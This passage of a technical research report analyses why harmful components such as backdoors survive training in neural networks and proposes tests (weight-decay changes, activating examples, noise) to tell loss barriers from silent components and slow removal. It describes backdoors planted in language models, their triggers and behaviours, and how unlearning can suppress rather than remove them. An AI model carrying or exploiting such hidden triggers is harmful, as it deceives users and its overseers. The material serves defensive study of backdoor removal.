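Switching a component off is a large change, whereas gradient descent makes small ones. On each example, the slope for a weight is the error multiplied by the response of the output to that weight. Two invented examples show how the average slope can be zero for different reasons:

| Case | Responses | Errors | Slopes | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
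| Silent component | 0 and 0 | 0.3 and −0.3 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Slopes cancel | 1 and 1 | 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.3 and −0.3 | 0 |
| No error | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Only the responses identify the silent component. Slopes cancel at any minimum, whether or not a barrier surrounds it, and zero error means the network already fits the data.

Squaring the slopes before averaging prevents them from cancelling. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) estimated such averages for weight matrices in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. They calculated the slopes for words sampled from the model's own predictions, so they did not need the correct answers. If the exact average is zero for some direction in the weights, a small step in that direction changes no predicted probability on any example. When a network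 is nearly certain of every answer, a small step in any direction hardly changes the probabilities, so it is better to measure the raw output scores.

Switching a component off can have a strong effect even when small changes to it have little effect. *AtP* (2024) reports that gradients badly underestimate the effect of many signals that steer attention, because the function that converts these signals into attention weights barely responds once one position dominates. The remedy is to recalculate the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network.

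*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a curvature term wherever the gradient estimate looks unreliable. This method flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B, and correcting their estimates cut the median error by 10%, 24% and 30% respectively. A component that matters when switched off but doesn't respond to small changes has a missing gradient, even though it isn't silent. One example is the pair of copies that held a useful unit below its cutoff.

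### The training loss as the component fades

The next measurement multiplies the component's output by a strength g and lowers g from 1 to 0 while recording the training loss. The loss should rise and then fall if there is a barrier, stay level if the component is silent, and fall gently if removal is slow. If the loss ends higher than it started, the component on its own does not raise the training loss, although it may belong to a larger circuit that does.

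Most experiments record only the end of this curve, where the component is gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the standard ways of deleting a component all lie on one scale of strength, and that the data determine where each one falls. This matters because other parts of the network can hide the effect of a deletion, making a strong component look weak. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later components partly make up for a missing attention head, though noisily. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes this apparent repair to later components that already opposed the deleted part in the intact model.

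Deleting a component can also exaggerate its importance, because later layers may never have received a signal of zero in training, and the loss may rise for that reason alone. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect "spoofing" and distinguish it from the loss of useful information. To reduce it, they replaced a component's output with whichever constant did the least damage. They tested this in GPT-2 Small, a small language model, on sentences in which the model has to name the person receiving something. For the median component, the best constant did 11% of the damage that zero did and 33% of the damage that the component's average output did.

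The choice of replacement value could reverse a diagnosis. Suppose a component randomly outputs 4.5 or 5.5, and the later layers need exactly 5. The squared error is 0.25 normally, 25 with the output set to zero, and 0 with the output set to 5. Setting it to zero makes the component look essential, but setting it to 5 shows that the component does harm. A bias in a later layer can often supply such a constant, so training could reach a network that uses it. Another common method replaces the component's output with its output on a random other example, which no fixed setting of the weights would reproduce.

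Li and Janson measured damage by comparing the altered model's predictions with those of the original. This comparison can show how important a component is, but it cannot show that deleting the component improved the model. Finding harmful components requires comparing the outputs with the correct answers, on the right data.

Merullo and colleagues' deletions show why it matters which data are used to measure harm. They trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images, then removed the weight directions with the lowest average curvature from two layers. Accuracy on validation images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the deleted directions had been reducing accuracy on those images. On the mislabelled training images, however, the share for which the classifier gave the stored wrong label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%. About 8% of all training images therefore lost an answer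 that training had counted as correct (own calculation), which almost certainly raised the training loss. That is enough to explain why gradient descent kept these directions, without any of the three accounts.

### Letting the other weights readjust

A hump may appear only because the rest of the network stays fixed while the component fades. In the example with the random output, fading the component to half strength raises the squared error from 0.25 to 6.3. If a bias supplies the missing 2.5 at the same time, the error falls to 0.06, and it reaches zero when the bias has replaced the component entirely (own calculation).

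To allow for this, researchers can fix the component at 95% strength, retrain the other weights on the training data until the loss stops falling, then lower the strength to 90% and repeat. They need to check that the other weights haven't rebuilt the component elsewhere. They should also measure the loss at points between successive settings, because retraining can jump across a barrier without the recorded losses showing it.

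In the earlier two-weight example, with a component and its correction, removing half of the component alone raises the loss by 0.25 in both versions. Letting the correction readjust reveals a difference between them: the loss is then 0.026 below its starting value in the early-saving version and 0.164 above it in the late-saving version (own calculation).

The same problem arises in whole networks. Kuditipudi and colleagues warn that fading half the units straight to zero can pass through high loss, even if the network works well once they are gone. Their proof avoids this in a three-layer network by using a path of six straight segments. In their experiment with a small image classifier, a single straight segment was enough to remove a fifth of the filters (the units of an image network).

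Each search for a low path gives only an upper limit on the barrier's height, because the lowest pass may be lower than any the search found. Failing to find a low path therefore does not prove that none exists. Using more starting points, allowing more bends in the path or adding a few spare units may lower the limit. Ruling out every low path takes a mathematical argument, like Zhang and colleagues' proof for two units.

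A search for a low-loss path should use the training data, because Lubana and colleagues found that curved paths often kept the loss low only on the kind of image used to find them. Even if the search finds such a path, gradient descent may be unable to follow it.

### Curvature in the direction of removal

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. Researchers can estimate it from the loss at three nearby strengths:

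curvature ≈ [L(g + h) − 2L(g) + L(g − h)] / h²

where h is a small change in strength. Where the slope is zero, positive curvature means that weakening the component slightly raises the loss, and negative curvature means that it lowers the loss. A silent component has a curvature of zero.

This estimate again holds the other weights fixed. If A is the curvature for the component, B the curvature for its correction and C the strength of their interaction, the curvature when the correction readjusts is A − C²/B. In the two-weight example, A and B are both 2, and the readjusted curvature is 1.5 with late saving and −0.205 with early saving (own calculation). The negative value indicates a downhill route that can't be seen from the component's own curvature, which is positive.

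Positive curvature alone does not establish a barrier around something harmful, because useful components have it too. It also says nothing about the loss further away. Several things can distort the estimate:

- **Noise.** Dividing by h² magnifies small errors. If each of the three losses has an independent error of 0.001 and h is 0.01, the error in the curvature is about 24 (own calculation). Using the same examples for all three losses removes most of this.
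- **Scale.** *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that ordinary curvature depends on how a network's weights are expressed. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged, but quadruples the curvature for the outgoing weight (own calculation). Measuring strength as a fraction of its present value avoids the problem. The same paper finds that curvature at a point and curvature over a finite distance can differ substantially in how well they explain performance on new data.
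- **Averaging.** Merullo and colleagues note that the loss on a memorised example can curve steeply in directions that look nearly flat across the whole dataset, because each example has its own steep directions. When they removed low-curvature directions from OLMo-2, exact recitation of memorised passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Perplexity on general text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase in loss of about 0.18 (own calculation), so those directions were not idle.

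Even computing the curvature is difficult in large models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, explain that the calculation to find the largest curvature across all directions can take hundreds of iterations and may never converge. Fast attention code often doesn't provide the second derivatives that the calculation needs. Most studies have therefore been limited to models with up to around 10 million weights.

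Kalra and colleagues search along one direction in weight space for the shortest step that raises the loss above its starting value. A shorter step means the loss curves more sharply. The search usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and they applied it to OLMo-2 models of up to 7 billion weights. They searched along the direction of the next training update, but the same method would work along a direction that removes the circuit. It would detect a barrier immediately. It could not distinguish a silent component from slow removal, because the loss would not rise in either case.

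They also measured how sharply the pretraining loss curves along the direction in which fine-tuning moves a model. This is close to the measurement needed to study removal, but it does not track a particular component. Merullo and colleagues removed identifiable parts of the weights, but they did so in a single edit, without measuring the loss between the original and edited weights or letting the other weights readjust.

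### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that the component is still in place and that training has settled as far as each explanation allows.

| Measurement | Loss barrier | Missing gradient (silent component) | Slow removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples on which switching it off changes the output | Some or all | None | Some or all |
| Response to small changes in its weights | Outputs respond, but the slopes cancel | No output responds | Outputs respond, with a small average slope towards removal |
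| Training loss as it fades alone | Rises first | Level | Falls gently |
| Training loss as it fades and other weights readjust | Rises first on every path | Level | Falls gently |
| Curvature in the direction of removal | Positive, even with readjustment | Zero | Close to zero |

The last column describes a component that raises the training loss. If weight decay alone is removing a component, the training loss stays level along the route, and the frozen network may look just like one with a silent component. Both explanations can then be true at once. Checking whether the weights were shrinking requires a second, earlier snapshot or more training.

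When a component and a correction exactly cancel, changing either one alone changes the outputs, but fading both together leaves the training loss unchanged. If the loss rises throughout the fade and stays higher after the network readjusts, the component is useful on the training data.

### Diagnosing the one-number example

The table gives these measurements for the opening example, taken at the resting points g = 0.997 for the barrier and g = 1 for the missing gradient. Slow removal has no resting point until the component is gone, so the table uses the starting point instead. All figures were calculated for this report.

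| | Loss barrier | Missing gradient | Slow removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Curvature | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in loss at 75% strength | +0.0545 | 0 | −0.0025 |
| At 50% | +0.0950 | 0 | −0.0050 |
| At 25% | +0.0485 | 0 | −0.0075 |
| At 0% | −0.0100 | 0 | −0.0100 |

The slope does not distinguish the barrier from the missing gradient, and complete deletion does not distinguish the barrier from slow removal. The curvature identifies the barrier but greatly overestimates its height. If the loss kept curving upwards at 3.14, complete removal would raise it by 1.56. Only the full curve shows that the loss rises by 0.095 before falling below its starting value. Readjustment cannot help here because there are no other weights to adjust.

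### Diagnosing the leftovers in the addition network

Nanda and colleagues found leftover waves in their modular-addition network after cleanup, and deleting them cut the loss on unseen pairs by about 70%. Their other measurements fill in part of the prediction table.

The leftovers almost certainly still affect the output scores on the training pairs. The general circuit's five cosine waves account for 95% of the variation in the scores over all pairs of numbers. Using only those five waves as the scores lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The remaining 5% could leave the training pairs unaffected only if it fell entirely on the other pairs, which is implausible for waves that run across the whole table of sums.

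Small changes to the leftovers therefore alter the scores, but there is almost no error left for those changes to reduce. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a margin of about 15.2 for the correct answer (own calculation). That is close to the margin at which 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct-class slope to zero, so measuring these slopes requires higher precision.

A loss barrier can be ruled out for some of the leftovers. In one test, Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the ReLU units' output that the general circuit uses, and the loss on unseen pairs halved to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Editing the one weight matrix that carries the units' output onwards could make the same change. After that matrix, this network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so the scores change linearly as the edit is phased in. Because the loss is convex in the scores, it cannot rise above its starting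 value on the way to a lower one. Likewise, if the complete edit lowers the training loss, that loss falls from the very first step (own derivation).

If removing these leftovers lowered the training loss, the gradient and weight decay would both shrink them, and they should have disappeared during the long training after cleanup. More likely, they help just enough on the training pairs to offset weight decay. They would then hurt performance on unseen pairs while helping in training, which fits none of the three explanations.

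This diagnosis is provisional without the training loss after these deletions. It also doesn't cover what the ten-direction edit leaves behind. Removing that might mean changing weights that feed into the ReLU units, where the convexity argument doesn't hold, so a barrier is still possible. The trained network is public, so anyone could apply the edit gradually and record the loss on the training pairs in 64-bit arithmetic.

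## Changes to training that separate the three accounts

Researchers can't tell from a frozen network whether a component is still shrinking. They can continue training two copies of the network, one as before and one with a single change to its training, and compare the component's strength in each. They need a continuous measure of strength, such as the size of the component's contribution to the output. Attack success can stay near 100% while a backdoor weakens and then fall abruptly, which makes gradual removal look sudden.

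### Training for longer

In the opening example, further training removed the component only in the slow-drift case. Weight decay makes this difference harder to detect, because it shrinks silent components too.

Switching off weight decay can distinguish all three accounts. In that example, with the same training settings, a decay coefficient of 0.1 lowers the strength g of the component behind the barrier from 0.997 to 0.963. If the other two components are also at 0.963 when the decay stops, then after 5,000 more steps the one behind the barrier has risen back to 0.997, the silent one is still at 0.963, and the slowly removed one has fallen to 0.913 (own calculation).

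A useful component would also recover, so researchers still have to check that deleting it lowers the training loss. With AdamW the recovery may be too small to see, because even a small gradient can keep a weight almost unchanged despite weight decay.

Each setting needs more than one training run, because the random seed alone can change how fast the weights shrink. Verma fitted this speed in five runs that differed only in their seed, and the fastest was 2.4 times the slowest.

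### Raising the weight decay

Doubling the decay coefficient λ halves the time a silent component takes to disappear. Drift along a flat set of minima speeds up in the same way, because it takes time of order 1/λ according to the theorem by Boursier and colleagues. Varying the weight decay therefore cannot separate these two accounts. If the loss itself is slowly removing the component, raising λ shortens the removal time less than proportionally. The 100,000 steps in the opening example fall to 69,000 at λ = 0.01 and 24,000 at λ = 0.1 (own calculation).

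A barrier should hold the component until the pressure reaches a threshold. To find it, treat the pressure as a constant slope P added to the slope of the loss:

total slope = 3.2g(1−g)(1−2g) + 0.01 + P

The component keeps shrinking as long as this total is positive. The first term is most negative at g = 0.79, where it is −0.308, so P has to exceed 0.298. The table shows what happens when g starts at 1 and there is no noise (own calculation).

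| Added slope P | Final strength | Steps to removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | never |
| 0.1 | 0.961 | never |
| 0.2 | 0.913 | never |
| 0.29 | 0.826 | never |
| 0.30 | 0 | 29,000 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 3,700 |

Real weight decay adds a slope of λg, which weakens as the component shrinks. The threshold for λ is then 0.387, nearly four times the typical coefficient for language models. With AdamW and no noise, the threshold would be about 2, because Adam scales up even a weak opposing slope to a full step (own calculation).

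A threshold can also appear only because the runs are too short. At this learning rate, shrinking a silent component to 1% of its initial size within 20,000 steps requires a λ of at least 0.23, but with 200,000 steps, 0.023 is enough (own calculation). If every run has the same length, weak decay seems to do nothing and strong decay seems to work. Repeating the experiment with runs ten times as long tests whether the threshold is real, since an apparent threshold falls to a tenth of its value and a real one does not change. Verma's estimate of the lowest decay coefficient at which networks grok depends on run length in this way.

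Removal times above the threshold also differ between the barrier example and free decay. Just above the threshold, the time in the barrier example scales as 1/√(P − 0.298), an exponent of ½, whereas free decay gives an exponent of 1. Verma fitted an exponent of 0.757 to the time networks took to grok, with a 95% interval of 0.725 to 0.799, which excludes both values. But the interval leaves out any uncertainty in the threshold, and the time to grok includes the time the general circuit takes to form.

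Weight decay strong enough to overcome a loss barrier may also ruin the network, as it did in Verma's runs at a coefficient of 10. Applying the extra decay only to the component's weights limits the damage.

### Adding examples that activate the component

Training examples that activate a silent component and penalise its effect should remove it quickly. A component behind a barrier was already active, so more examples of this kind should make little difference.

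In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this one on six language models of 1 to 8 billion weights. The models had eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its sentiment positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the text that followed unchanged. They trained a control copy on the same kind of text without triggers.

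In Llama-3.1-8B, the control run on about 20,000 clean samples left all the backdoors working, while 20 steps that included about 200 samples with the trigger were more than enough to suppress a targeted one (sample counts are own calculations). The loss on triggered text posed no serious barrier to the change in behaviour. However, the control run was too short to rule out slow drift, since Souly and colleagues saw attack success decline over thousands of steps on clean text.

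### Raising the noise or the learning rate

Halving the batch size doubles the noise. In the barrier example, if the noise strength starts at 0.01, the exponential escape law predicts that the first halving cuts the average wait from 37 million steps to 320,000, and a second cuts it to roughly 30,000 (own calculation).

The same change has no effect on a silent component, since every batch gives it a gradient of zero. If the loss is slowly removing a component, the removal takes about as long as before under SGD and up to 1.4 times as long under Adam, because Adam takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy (own calculation).

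Raising the learning rate is a less clean test because all three accounts predict that it would speed up removal. It can also damage the rest of the network, as it did in Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. Tracking a useful component of similar size shows whether the harmful one shrank more than the general damage would explain.

The table splits slow removal into two cases because a component that raises the training loss responds differently to changes in training than one that only weight decay is shrinking.

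| Change to training | Loss barrier | Silent component | Slow removal by the loss | Slow drift from weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train longer without weight decay | No decline | No decline | Steady decline | No decline |
| Double the weight decay | No removal below a threshold, sudden removal above it | Time halves | Time falls by less than half | Time halves |
| Add activating examples | Little change | Prompt removal | Little change if it was already active | Prompt removal if they expose the harm |
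| Halve the batch size | Wait may fall a hundredfold | No change | No change with SGD, slower with Adam | Little change |

The last column covers cases like the three-weight model, where the errors cancelled on the training sum. They would not cancel on an example such as 1 + 2 + 5, so training on it would produce a gradient.

### An order of tests

The first test is to continue training without weight decay. If the component keeps shrinking, training is removing it slowly, and the rate of shrinkage gives a rough estimate of the time left.

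If the circuit does not shrink, the next step is to train another copy of the model on examples that activate it. If the circuit then shrinks within tens or hundreds of steps, this points to a missing gradient. If it still does not shrink, a third set of copies is trained with extra weight decay on the circuit's weights alone, at several strengths and for two run lengths. A loss barrier is indicated if the decay strength needed to shrink the circuit is the same for both run lengths. The batch-size test can confirm this, but it may take a long time.

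Suppose researchers find a component at strength 0.963 in a network trained with a decay coefficient of 0.1. The component sits behind the barrier from the opening example, but the researchers don't know this. They start each test from a fresh copy of the network. The added examples would give a silent component an average slope of 2. The last two columns show what the researchers would have seen if one of the other accounts were true (own calculation).

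| Test | Steps | Strength measured | If silent | If slowly removed by the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay off | 5,000 | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.913 |
| Activating examples, weight decay off | 500 | 0.989 | 0 | 0.958 |
| Decay of 0.3 on the component | 20,000 | 0.868 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Decay of 0.4 on the component | 20,000 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 |

The rise in the first test shows that the training loss is keeping the component in place. Deleting the component lowers that loss by about 0.012, so the component is not useful. The threshold lies between the last two tests, where the value falls from 0.868 to 0. In a real network, differences this small may be lost in measurement error, and the first test would need more steps.

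### Suppression or removal

Training on a known trigger may stop the bad behaviour but leave most of the circuit intact. For example, the trigger unit from the section on missing gradients computes z = wt + b, with w = 2 and b = −1, and adds 3z to the output when z is positive. If the network is trained to give the correct answer on the trigger (t = 1), gradient descent lowers both w and b by about 0.5, until z reaches zero. The unit then adds nothing to the output on the trigger, so it receives no more gradient. Its outgoing weight has fallen only from 3 to 2.92. On a slightly stronger trigger, with t = 1.2, the unit still adds 0.87 to the output, compared with 4.2 before training (own calculation).

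Gradient ascent, a common way to unlearn a backdoor, can reduce attack success to zero while the trigger still controls the output. It raises the loss on triggered examples labelled with the attacker's answer. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) explains why the trigger may then produce a different wrong answer. Gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises every other class's score in proportion to its current probability. If the attacker's class has a probability of 0.90 and the other two have 0.08 and 0.02, the second class's score rises four times as much as the third's, whichever of them is correct (own example).

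Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same predictions, and form similar internal signals, whether or not a text contains the trigger. Comparing the predictions with and without the trigger is also a better test than counting how often the model gives the attacker's answer, because it detects a trigger that has been redirected to a different answer.

Another check is how quickly the behaviour comes back with retraining. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained image classifiers that various defences had apparently cleaned. They used five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. After two of the strongest defences, attack success recovered to about 82% and 85% on average. Networks that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from so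 little training, so the defences must have left something behind.

Networks that had been fine-tuned on the real trigger with correct labels also resisted relearning the backdoor. Min and colleagues found that this fine-tuning had moved them further from the backdoored weights than the other defences had. Removing the backdoor would produce this resistance, but so could a strongly learned rule to ignore that particular trigger.

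To distinguish these, researchers have to test inputs that played no part in the unlearning. Min and colleagues also searched for small changes to the images that would revive the backdoor without changing any weights. The changes they first found also fooled clean networks, so they added a term to the search to prevent that. A revival test therefore needs a clean network as a control.

### Does unlearning carry over to unknown triggers?

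In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, removing one backdoor often weakened others, which matters because developers rarely know every trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected it. The two fixed sentences still triggered their backdoors almost every time after any other kind of backdoor was removed. Removal weakened other backdoors more when the learning rate was higher or a larger share of samples contained the trigger.

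Removing one backdoor could also affect backdoors learned at a different stage of training. Two models had learned their French and German backdoors during pretraining and their other backdoors later. In the larger model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because scores on three standard tests stayed within about a point of the control model's in most cases.

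Bouger and colleagues compared how removing each backdoor changed the signals inside the model. Removing one backdoor tended to disable another when it changed those signals in much the same way as removing the other would have. Attack success stayed high until the resemblance passed a certain point and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop need not indicate a barrier, because attack success is a yes-or-no measure averaged over samples.

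These results may still reflect suppression. All eight triggers had the same form, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of three rare words. To test this, they replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. This pair was a poor choice for the test, because carry-over between the two backdoors was already limited before the trigger changed. The researchers also did not retrain the models to see how fast the backdoors would return, so the carry-over is better evidence about behaviour than about the circuits behind it.

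Bouger and colleagues suggest deliberately planting known backdoors and then removing them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a defence of this kind. Its first version used gradient ascent, which removed the unknown backdoors but also destroyed the model's watermark, a hidden signature that identifies its owner. The paper attributes this to indiscriminate damage to the weights and replaces gradient ascent with a gentler method. A watermark is a useful control because if a change erases it along with the backdoor, we learn little about why the backdoor had survived.

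### Activating silent parts without the trigger

Adding noise to a network's weights can activate a silent component even when the defender doesn't know its trigger. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each unit's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to maximise the network's error on clean images. With this noise, a backdoored network misclassifies many clean images as the attacker's class. The defence then fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the noise.

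The comparison with plain fine-tuning is informative because the only difference is the loss computed under noise. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10.

| Attack and its trigger | Before | Plain fine-tuning | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small patch | 99.4% | 87.8% | 2.0% |
| Blend, a faint overlaid image | 100% | 100% | 4.1% |
| WaNet, a slight warping | 99.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
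| IAD, a pattern that varies by image | 97.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Bpp, coarser colours | 99.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% |

Xu and colleagues argue that plain fine-tuning fails because clean images do not activate the backdoor. That could explain the first two rows. In the other three, fine-tuning on clean images was enough, so those backdoors probably depended on weights that the model also uses for clean images. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 93.8% to 93.4% with plain fine-tuning and to 92.4% with noise.

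The first two rows don't prove that the backdoor survives because its units are silent, either. Training a network to withstand the worst nearby changes to its weights also moves it towards flatter regions of the loss, so Karim and colleagues' sharp-minima explanation predicts the same result. Recording whether the noise switches on the units that carry the backdoor would help decide between the two explanations.

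This method can also fail when the trigger unit is too far from switching on. Suppose an ordinary image gives the unit a signal of t = 0.4, so that z is −0.2. Raising w by 20% and shrinking b by 20% lifts z to 0.16 and switches the unit on. At t = 0, however, z equals the bias, −1, and no factor close to 1 makes it positive (own calculation). The noise would have to raise t by changing earlier layers. The search for the noise also relies on gradients, and a unit that is off provides none. Xu and colleagues start the search from random noise, which may happen to switch the unit on.

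### Mixed cases

A component can be inactive on the training data and also face a loss barrier when activated. Suppose its loss on triggered examples follows the barrier curve from the opening example, and the decay coefficient is 0.1. Without triggered examples, the component's strength halves every 6,900 steps. If every example contains the trigger, the barrier holds the strength at 0.963, so adding activating data stops a removal that was already under way.

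The barrier scales with the proportion of examples that contain the trigger. If only 1% do, the slopes that hold the component in place are a hundred times weaker, and the threshold for the decay coefficient drops from 0.387 to 0.0039. Ordinary weight decay then removes the component almost as fast as if it were silent (own calculation). If a component responds to activating examples and then stalls, researchers should try a smaller share of those examples before concluding that the barrier will keep the component in place.
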